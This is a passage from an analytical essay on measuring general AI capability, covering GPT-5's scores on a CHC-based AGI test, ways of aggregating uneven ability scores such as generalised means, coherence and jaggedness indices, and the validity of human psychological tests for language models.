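Poor vision also lowers a system's score under other headings. Evaluators give the Raven's puzzles once as pictures and once as verbal descriptions, for 2 points each, and GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that the best models did better than most people on the descriptions, but that models did worse than most people on the pictures. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but the article gives his own views.) They also describe an engineer who enlarged a set of visual logic puzzles without changing the logic. The models did much worse on the enlarged versions, although a person would hardly notice the difference. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for induction more because of poor vision than poor reasoning.

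Many parts of the test have a pass mark, so a system can improve a lot without gaining a point. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, for example, a system has to score above 80% on a benchmark called SPACE, among other things. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of this benchmark GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 43.8% and GPT-5 got 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people but still scored zero for visual reasoning.

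Scoring for invented facts is also all-or-nothing. A system earns 4 points if, without searching the internet, it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5's rate was above 30%. A model that got this down to 6% would be far more trustworthy but would still get zero, and a further drop to 4% would add all 4 points. The total is useful for finding gaps, but changes in it are a poor guide to how fast a system is improving.

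### How GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues divide its 10 points among nine tasks, including recalling a story.

The evaluator gives the system a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plot lines. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Next, the evaluator opens a new session, switches off external tools such as internet search, and asks about the plot, the characters' motives and the central conflict. The system earns 1 point if it gets the gist right, even if it doesn't remember the exact wording.

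GPT-5 fails because using a language model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training and determine how it responds. Whatever the model reads during a session goes only into its context window, the text it can take into account when it writes an answer. GPT-5 can discuss the story while it is in the context window, but the new session starts with an empty window, so GPT-5 can't recall the story.

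GPT-4 and GPT-5 also scored zero on the other eight tasks, for the same reason. In one, the evaluator teaches the system an invented cipher and two days later asks it to use the cipher. In another, a user says she always wants the Oxford comma, and a week later the evaluator checks whether the system still uses it without a reminder. Other tasks involve films, phone numbers and circuit diagrams.

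Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia", and the comparison with a patient who can't form new memories is apt. GPT-5 could still draw on what it had learned in training, so it scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge despite scoring 0 for storage.

### Does a workaround count as an ability?

People who use language models work around the missing memory. A programmer who wants a model to know a large body of code can put all of it into the context window. A company can keep its documents in a database and use software to search for relevant passages and add them to each question. Hendrycks and colleagues call such methods "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They think these methods give a brittle illusion of generality, and that people who mistake it for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

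They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that build up information over days or weeks. They say search makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts from its training, but a database of documents is not a memory of the system's own experience, which has to grow and change as the system works. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it has new experiences.

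One objection is that a successful workaround is an ability. Two systems might both answer every question about the story correctly after 48 hours, one because it changed its weights and the other because it looked up a saved copy of the text. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the systems apart. By Morris and colleagues' first principle, both remember the story.

Still, one argument for banning tools is that people take memory tests without notes, so a comparison with people should test the machine under the same conditions. The ban also helps locate a weakness, which matters if the system will later have to work without its database.

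But Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply the ban everywhere. They allow internet search for the point on current affairs, which includes questions such as who the president of the United States is. They presumably had little choice, since a model whose weights don't change can't answer questions about last week's events without looking them up. Still, search earns credit there but not in the tests of memory. Their general rule also leaves some cases unclear. For example, the software around a chatbot can save a note that a user likes the Oxford comma and add it to every later conversation, and it isn't obvious whether that software is an external tool or part of the system.

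Part of the disagreement is factual. An evaluator could test whether long contexts and search break down over weeks by allowing them and running the memory tests for that long. If they do break down, the system would fail even without a ban on them. If the system passed, the remaining dispute would be about the word "memory", and for most purposes, including judging how dangerous the system is, its ability to do the task would matter more.

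Later evidence shows how much the way a system carries information forward can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's 2026 model with two harnesses, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory during a test. One harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning effort setting, the model scored 54.8% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second, at less than half the cost.

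ARC Prize wasn't testing long-term memory, and a puzzle takes much less time than a week of work. But with the same weights, the model scored either about half marks or nearly full marks, depending on how the software handled its past reasoning. This makes it harder to dismiss such methods as inefficient, and it means a score for "the model" can be very different from a score for the system people use. It would make sense to publish two scores for memory, one with these aids and one without.

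### Limits, and what the score says about newer systems

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their list of abilities leaves out some, such as skill in moving the body. The examples are all in English, and those for culture lean towards the United States. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects. The ten abilities also overlap, so their scores are not independent measurements. Following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory.

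"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that equal weights are only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead. A system with full marks on everything but a zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would forget each day's work by the next day. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten scores and not just the total. This is good advice, though most people who cite the work quote only the totals, 27% and 57%.

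Those two figures are also out of date, since they describe systems from 2025 and earlier. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a careful rescoring of a 2026 model. Newer models would probably do better on some parts, but any estimate of how much better would be a guess, especially because so many of the missing points depend on pass marks.

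Khoja and Hiscott considered what it would take to close each gap that GPT-5 left. They expected ordinary research and engineering to be enough for nearly all of them. They thought the large companies hadn't made sound a priority, since a start-up, Sesame AI, had much better voice models. They were less sure about intuitive physics, where the best models did barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. They thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough, about as big as the first reasoning models in 2024.

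Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article, he wrote that the newest models had made him "more confident" in this forecast, but he and Hiscott did not publish new scores with the note.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months, or about one point a month. At that rate it would reach 95% in the autumn of 2028. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a system with no long-term memory storage can't score more than 90%. Reaching 95% requires at least half of the points for that ability, and GPT-5 scored no higher on it than GPT-4.

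## How should uneven abilities be combined into one number?

A system that scores 50% on each of the ten abilities tested by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same average as one that scores 100% on five of them and zero on the rest, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Several researchers have proposed stricter rules for combining scores, or separate measures of how uneven a system's abilities are.

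### Generalised means

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, belongs to a family called generalised means. If x₁ to xₙ are a system's scores on n abilities, as shares of full marks, the generalised mean with exponent p is:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. Lowering p gives the low scores more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all n scores multiplied together. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

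The table applies this to a simple pair of scores and to GPT-5's ten scores from December 2025 (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30%).

| p | Name | Scores of 100% and 25% | GPT-5's ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 62.5% | 57% |
| 0.5 | None | 56% | 49% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50% | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 40% | 0% |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 25% | 0% |

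GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage explains the collapse. At p = 0.5 the zero adds nothing to the sum, but the other nine scores still count. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would also get zero, so the geometric mean couldn't distinguish it from GPT-5. The median has the opposite fault of ignoring how low the lowest scores are. GPT-5's median is 50%, and it would stay at 50% if the storage score rose from zero to 40%.

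The geometric mean also depends heavily on how testers group the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities. If they had counted them as one, GPT-5 would have earned 4 of the 20 possible points on it, or 20%. With nine abilities and no zeros, its geometric mean would be 54%.

### The coherence measure

Fares Fourati argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential area. He points out that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex machine can limit the whole, neither of which is taken into account by an average.

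Fourati averages the generalised mean over every value of p from −1 to 1. He does this by plotting the mean against p, finding the area under the curve, and dividing it by 2, the width of the range. He goes no lower than −1 because at very low values of p, the mean barely changes unless the weakest ability improves. To deal with zeros, he raises any score below one in a million to one in a million.

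GPT-5 has a coherence score of 24% and GPT-4 has 7%, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%. Fourati used the October 2025 scores. With the December scores, which give GPT-5 one point less for working memory, its coherence score is about 23%.

The floor matters more than its size suggests. Fourati says that one in a million is small enough not to affect the ability scores, which is true, but it does affect the means. Here are the results for the December scores with three different floors:

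| Floor | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 49% | 48% |

Fourati interprets the floor as the lowest ability that a test can detect. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores in whole points out of ten, so the lowest score above zero is 10%. A floor of 10% therefore seems easier to defend under Fourati's interpretation than a floor of one in a million, and it doubles GPT-5's coherence score.

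Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the December scores, its arithmetic mean would be 60%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would rise from 23% to 54%. That large an increase might be fair if poor memory were holding back every other ability, but the formula assumes this and would give the same increase for the same improvement from zero in any other ability.

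As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which one version of the model got about 18% and another about 10%. This is weak support, because a score on the puzzles depends on how hard their designers made them. Fourati's own data include two mathematics benchmarks on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% and 1%, so almost any figure could match some benchmark.

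Those data come from a second trial, in which he applied the measure to 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a coherence score of 67%. A single test reversed the order of two other models. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%) but a lower geometric mean (40% against 42%), because it got 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. The reversal matters to someone who needs a model to operate a computer, but probably not to someone who needs a translator.

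*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which ranks organisations by how efficiently they use AI, suggests using stricter means, such as the geometric mean, mainly as a check on the arithmetic mean. If the arithmetic and geometric means produce similar rankings, the choice between them hardly matters. If the rankings differ a lot, high scores in some areas are offsetting a serious weakness in another, and the separate scores are worth examining.

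### Sorting tasks by difficulty

Generalised means count 40% on one ability as equal to 40% on another, although one test may be harder. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) sorts tasks by difficulty instead. It defines a system as fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one. An assistant that could do all simple tasks but no harder ones would therefore be highly general, unlike a system that solved some very hard problems but failed trivial ones.

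One method is to plot the share of tasks a system gets right at each level of difficulty, h. The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ. Multiplying the share at each level by h gives a second curve, and the area under it, M, is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The "spread" is √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Suppose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10, and three systems each get half of the tasks right:

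| Tasks the system gets right | Capability (Ψ) | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. On that scale the three systems get 1, 0 and −1.

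Taking the difficulty of questions into account can reverse a judgement of generality based on how much the scores vary. In one example, two agents have the same average over six tasks. The first does about equally well on all six, while the second fails two completely, so the first agent's scores vary less. The second is still more general, because it gets the easy questions of every kind right and fails only as they get harder, while the first misses every question of one kind, including the easy ones.

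They applied the metric to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to continue series of letters. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic patterns, did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. These programs could solve hard series that fitted their pattern but not easy ones that followed a different rule. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03, so the researchers could predict almost nothing about a person's generality from their capability.

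The metric measures generality only relative to the tasks in the test, which is narrower than its name suggests. A calculator that got every sum right up to a certain length and none beyond it would have infinite generality in a test of arithmetic. In one benchmark, simple learning programs scored as more general than people of similar capability, but this does not show that the programs had a wider range of abilities.

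The results also depend on how researchers measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one measure (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under the other (0.11).

The problem gets worse when the tasks are as different as calculus and remembering a story. If difficulty means how many people fail, GPT-5 is not very general, because it can do advanced mathematics but can't remember a story for two days, which most people find easy. If difficulty means how much computing a task requires, the tasks could rank in quite a different order. Measuring a chatbot's breadth this way would require one scale of difficulty for every kind of task, and the choice of scale would affect the result.

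### Measuring jaggedness

Another approach is to measure unevenness directly. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, propose a "jaggedness index" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. They cap z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. It is 0 if the model has the same z-score on every task, even if it is far worse than people at all of them.

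They give a worked example with two tasks, a mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| Model | Mathematics z-score | Puzzle z-score | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more at the puzzles. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The example also mixes reference groups, since they describe the people in the mathematics comparison as experts but not those in the puzzle comparison. If ordinary adults had taken the contest, both models might well have reached the cap of 3, and the indexes would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

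The tests' maximum scores also distort the index. A perfect score on the 15-question contest gives a z-score of 2.50, while a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57, so a model that got everything right would have an index of 0.47 instead of 0. Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, so its measured lead over people there could hardly grow, even if its ability improved a lot. Ceilings like this could account for some of the apparent smoothing of future models.

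Tests without a ceiling can make stronger models look more jagged. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) put 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature, to 30 variants of 19 language models. Each model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to its earlier ones. Its score was the number of acceptable ideas, with no upper limit. The strongest models, from 2025, averaged more than 30 ideas per question, but their counts ranged from very low to very high. Weaker models had consistently low counts.

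Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more uneven from question to question. Part of this must come from their scoring, which counts ideas. Counts can't go below zero, so a model that averages three ideas has little room to vary. There is therefore no simple answer yet to whether AI systems become more or less jagged as they improve. Their finding and the one for Gemini could both be correct, since theirs concerns questions within a single skill and the Gemini finding concerns different skills.

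*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes testing whether a jagged profile is stable by measuring the ten abilities again under altered conditions and correlating the two sets of scores. A high correlation means the system has kept the same strengths and weaknesses. But the correlation would be perfect even if every score fell by half, so the paper adds a separate measure of how far the scores fall. This measure gives more weight to central abilities such as reasoning and memory storage than to speed.

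### When does a weak ability limit the whole?

Averages overstate how well a system does at a job in which every step has to succeed. *On Jaggedness* (2026) models such a job by multiplying the success rates for its steps. If a system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of ten steps and 20% of the time at the tenth, its average success rate is 91%, but it completes the whole job only 18% of the time.

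If a person takes over the weak step and succeeds 95% of the time, the pair completes the job 87% of the time. The system's weakness no longer matters much, although the system hasn't changed. This only works if someone can separate the weak step from the rest, and according to the essay, some jobs are too messy to divide.

For other jobs, one success is enough. A mathematician who can reliably check proofs can ignore a hundred bad ones if the next is correct, so the system's best performance matters most. A generalised mean can represent this too, because raising p above 1 gives more influence to the highest scores. Fourati uses only values of p up to 1, so his measure leaves out every case in which strengths should count for more than they do in an ordinary average.

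His argument that abilities depend on one another also relies mainly on evidence about people. For example, he cites research that links children's reasoning to their working memory and speed. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument, since it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing despite having no long-term memory storage. Poor memory may still prevent it from doing a job that lasts for weeks.

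Even when one skill builds directly on another, weakness in the underlying skill may not explain every failure. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a neural network trained on an artificial task in which correct predictions depended partly on sums the network had to work out. The network learned the sums unevenly, which explained some but not all of its bad predictions.

Tests of long tasks give some support to the idea of a bottleneck. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment in which language models ran a simulated business. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and never recovered. These failures had no clear connection to the limits of the models' context windows, so larger windows might not have prevented them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that people cope better with long tasks because they notice their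 mistakes and change course, even when a machine is better at each step. If so, a weakness in monitoring one's own work could matter more than its weight in an average suggests, though the paper assumes this and doesn't measure it.

Tools and other systems can make up for some weaknesses. Morris, Altman and colleagues measure the model alone against people without aids, but acknowledge that tools could change the results for both. Mathur and colleagues found that combinations of models produced more acceptable ideas than any single model, partly because the models were strong in different fields. Combining models works well when the goal is a long list of ideas, since one model's bad answers don't spoil another's good ones. It would help less in a job with ten essential steps if all the models failed at the same one.

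## Can machines be compared fairly with a sample of people?

The jaggedness index compares a model with the average person on each task, then combines the results into one number. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, instead give a system ten separate results, each showing where the system would rank in a sample of adults. They thought earlier proposals, including the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

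### Ten faculties

The framework has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which require several basic faculties at once.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
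| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching between approaches |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

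The CHC-based test has no separate headings for attention, metacognition or social cognition. It does have one for speed. Burnell and colleagues leave that heading out because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to record it.

They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan seems likely to struggle with long jobs, for example, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

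The framework also sets rules for the tests. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. Testers should keep the questions private, so that no model has seen the answers in training, and should include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. They should also vary the format, because the quirks of a format such as multiple choice can raise or lower a score.

An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results, because Google DeepMind builds the kind of system it proposes to measure. But that auditor wouldn't choose the ten faculties or the reference group. Aguilera Briones argues that who sets a definition also needs scrutiny, because even a sound criterion is less suitable as a public standard when the company that wrote it profits from the verdict.

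### From scores to percentiles

The people in the sample do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, testers then give each person and the system an overall score and work out the system's percentile within the sample.

Reporting a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties shows weaknesses that strong faculties can hide in a total score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. They illustrate such patterns with three hypothetical profiles.

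Even within a single faculty, though, an average can hide a weakness. Memory in this framework includes both general knowledge and the recall of particular events. Suppose testers give equal weight to a quiz on facts and a story that the test-taker has to recall two days later. A typical adult gets 40% on the quiz and 60% on the story, an average of 50%. A system gets 95% and 10%, an average of 52.5%. It beats the typical adult on memory, although it recalled almost none of the story. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tasks, but they mention simple aggregation and item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate ability from which questions someone got right and how hard those questions were. Publishing the results for each task as well would expose such gaps.

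The sample also has to be large to support claims about its upper end. Whether a system reaches the 99th percentile depends on one person in a sample of 100 adults, and on about ten in a sample of 1,000.

An AI system may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, which adds uncertainty to the comparison. A person who gets 90% on a quiz would probably miss many of the same questions if they took it again the next day. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right could miss different ones every time. The two would have the same percentile, but no one could fully rely on the model for any question. If its attempts were independent, it would get a given question right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Google DeepMind has since released a benchmark for this problem. Launched on 24 November, it uses 544 prompts to check whether models answer simple everyday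 questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### The model or the whole system?

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their memory tests, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Testers may not be able to isolate the model, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. Even if they could, the model's score wouldn't show how the product performs when people use it.

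They accept the odd consequence that a model's measured intelligence depends on the harness around it, and compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% only with a special test setup.

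Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests its ability to search and is a poor measure of its memory. Burnell and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the people in the sample have the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still tests searching. Someone deciding whether to use a system as a research assistant should probably test it with the tools it would have at work, but testing it without them is more useful for finding out why it fails.

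Even a good profile wouldn't be enough for the hiring decision. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system also has to test it on the actual work.

### The search for better tests

Good benchmarks already existed for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and their announcement of a competition to fill these gaps added executive functions. Google DeepMind held the competition with Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design benchmarks for the five faculties, with $200,000 in prizes.

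GAUGE, a test of metacognition, won one of the four grand prizes. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, explains that GAUGE checks whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty also declines to answer. The designers tried it on eight models, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts. Comparing what a model reports with what it does is sensible, because a model could learn to sound modest without becoming more careful.

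Turn Bench, a benchmark that won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple games whose rules or goals may change partway through. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but kept building. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* reports that five people tried the other set of games, which involve battles between creatures, and found them easy. It also acknowledges that the models may not have been making their best effort, and that nobody has shown that a good score on Turn Bench predicts good performance elsewhere.

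A third entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), asks models to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program finds the best possible schedule, and the model scores from 0 to 100 depending on how close it comes. The average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, where the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 53.8. The largest problems have 3,360 slots to fill, so a person working by hand might do much worse than any of the models. The benchmark shows where a model's planning fails, but without people's scores it can't show the model's percentile among people.

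The judging also drew complaints. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* relays internet commenters' claims that AI wrote one of the winning entries. It offers little evidence beyond those comments, and a benchmark could be useful even if AI wrote it.

Once the framework's tests are written, someone has to give them to a large, representative sample of adults. Turn Bench had five testers, which would allow percentiles only in steps of 20. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a profile of a real system that covers all ten faculties and uses the kind of sample Burnell and colleagues propose.

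### An attempt with 36 people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer than most studies to a fair comparison with people for some of the listed abilities. It tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It also tested 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students on 153 of the questions, which took them up to five hours each.

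| Test-takers | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring model | 66.8 |
| Engineers (average) | 66.7 |
| Doctoral students (average) | 65.8 |
| High-school students (average) | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 42.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best model slightly surpasses the human groups. Its lead over the engineers is a tenth of a point, and a different sample of 12 engineers could easily have reversed the order. The difference between the median model and all three groups is more convincing.

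The results for separate skills also need careful interpretation. The highest model score beat all three groups' averages on nine of 13 skills, while the median model did so on only one. If different models got the highest scores on different skills, no single model has that profile, the same problem as with the OECD's ratings. Because the comparison uses group averages, it also doesn't show how many individual people each model would beat.

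### Digit recall and construct validity

More participants would make these comparisons more precise, but wouldn't show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, one task in AwarenessBench is supposed to measure how stable a model's self-image is. Testers ask a question such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" ten times and give higher scores for more consistent answers. A one-line program that always printed "vanilla" would get full marks. Li and colleagues left this task out of the human comparison because it doesn't transfer to people.

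Even a well-established human test can measure something different when a machine takes it. In the standard digit recall test, a psychologist reads out digits at about one per second and the person repeats them. Most adults manage around seven. They have to hold the digits in mind because the sounds are gone, and some people can hold more than others, so their scores reflect their working memory.

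A language model asked to repeat a list of digits gets them as text that stays in its context window while it answers, so it only has to copy them. A capable model could repeat a list far longer than any person could remember, but this would show very little about how much information it can keep track of while working on a problem.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including this one, on 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared the results with published data on people. The models got 75% of nine-digit lists right, against 33% for people. When they had to repeat three digits backwards, they got 61% right, against 96% for people. If both tasks measured how many digits a test-taker can hold in mind, it would be very strange for the models to do better with nine digits than with three. Hou and colleagues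 say that these scores don't estimate capacity, because the digits remained visible.

A word-learning task had a similar problem. People go through the same list five times and recall, on average, about one and a half more words each time. The models' recall fell slightly between rounds. They could see the list throughout, so they had little need to learn it.

Most of the models in this experiment were much weaker than the best systems of 2026. All but three answered without reasoning first, and some were very small, so their trouble reversing three digits is a poor guide to what leading systems can do. But even a stronger model that got every list right would still be copying visible text.

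### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance across two populations if test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever population they belong to. In a simple version, let θ be someone's ability and X their score:

X = a + bθ + error

Here a is the expected score of someone with an ability of zero, and b is how much the expected score rises with each extra unit of ability. A fair comparison requires a and b to be the same in both populations.

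Suppose a reasoning test is in English, and every non-native speaker scores two points lower than they would in their first language. Then the intercept a is two points lower for non-native speakers, while the slope b is unchanged. The test still ranks non-native speakers correctly against one another, but it underestimates their reasoning relative to that of native speakers. The problem is worse when a machine takes a digit recall test. A model that copies every list perfectly gets full marks whatever its working memory is like, so b is zero. Its score would place it at the top of the human distribution for working memory, even though the test hadn't measured the model's working memory.

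Percentile profiles need both conditions because they compare a member of one population with members of another. Researchers could check the conditions by giving a set of related tests to many people and many AI systems, estimating a and b for each test in both groups, and seeing whether the estimates match. However, it is hard to find enough separate AI systems. Hou and colleagues' 54 models belong to only 23 families, and models in a family tend to resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 54 people would.

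Hou and colleagues also sorted the 13 tasks into five groups that psychologists would recognise, such as working memory and metacognition. They tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on a given task, after accounting for its general level across the battery. The psychological groups did not predict scores reliably better than random groups. This evidence is weak because each group had only two or three tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that three tests that measure working memory in people can be combined into one working-memory score for a machine.

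*CogGym* (2026) instead tests whether models give the same answers as people. It compares the answers of 50 models with those of people in 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning, using R², the share of the variation in one set of answers that another set accounts for. In text experiments, the highest R² between a model and people was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human sample. In video experiments, the figures were 0.43 and 0.92.

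This doesn't make the models worse than people, because a system could differ by being right more often. Burnell and colleagues' framework is about what a system accomplishes, so a good answer reached in an unfamiliar way still counts. But when the answers differ this much, it is risky to assume that a human test measures the same ability in people and models.

### Abilities that everyone has

CHC theory comes from correlations between people's test scores. If everyone gets the same score on a test, its correlation with any other test is undefined, because the formula divides by the test's standard deviation, which is zero. Test writers also usually drop questions that everyone answers correctly, because those questions can't help to rank people. The theory could therefore leave out an ability that nearly all adults share, and a machine might lack that ability.

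Hou and colleagues, for example, report results for people and models on a false-belief task, in which someone moves an object while a character is away and the test-taker has to say where the character will look for it. People were right 98% of the time, so the task hardly distinguishes one adult from another, but the models tested averaged only 77%.

Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. Psychologists design and calibrate their tests for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to interpret a model's score as its intelligence or personality unless researchers have validated the test for AI systems. They want tests made specifically for AI, perhaps with the methods psychologists use to validate tests for people.

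A defender of the CHC-based test could point out that it showed GPT-5 could not remember a new story for two days, which nearly everyone can do. People differ in how well they store memories, so CHC theory includes this ability even though almost nobody lacks it entirely. The objection therefore applies mainly to abilities in which healthy adults barely differ.

Burnell and colleagues have a stronger reply, because their list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, as well as differences between healthy people. A patient who loses an ability after a brain injury can reveal its importance to everyone else, who takes it for granted. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as measuring distance with lasers.

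Sühr and colleagues are right about how to interpret the scores, but their argument doesn't rule out testing AI with human tasks. If a system can't work out where a character will look for a moved object, that is a limitation, whatever the task measures in people. Tests made only for AI would also make it hard to say whether a system is as broadly able as a person, as most definitions of AGI require.

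Percentiles work poorly for easy tasks, however. Suppose 95% of adults get full marks on a task. A system with full marks outperforms only the other 5%, so it lands at the 5th percentile. Counting ties as half a win would raise it to about the 52nd, but one small mistake would still drop it to the 5th or below. A pass mark would make more sense for abilities that almost everyone has.

### Rating the questions instead

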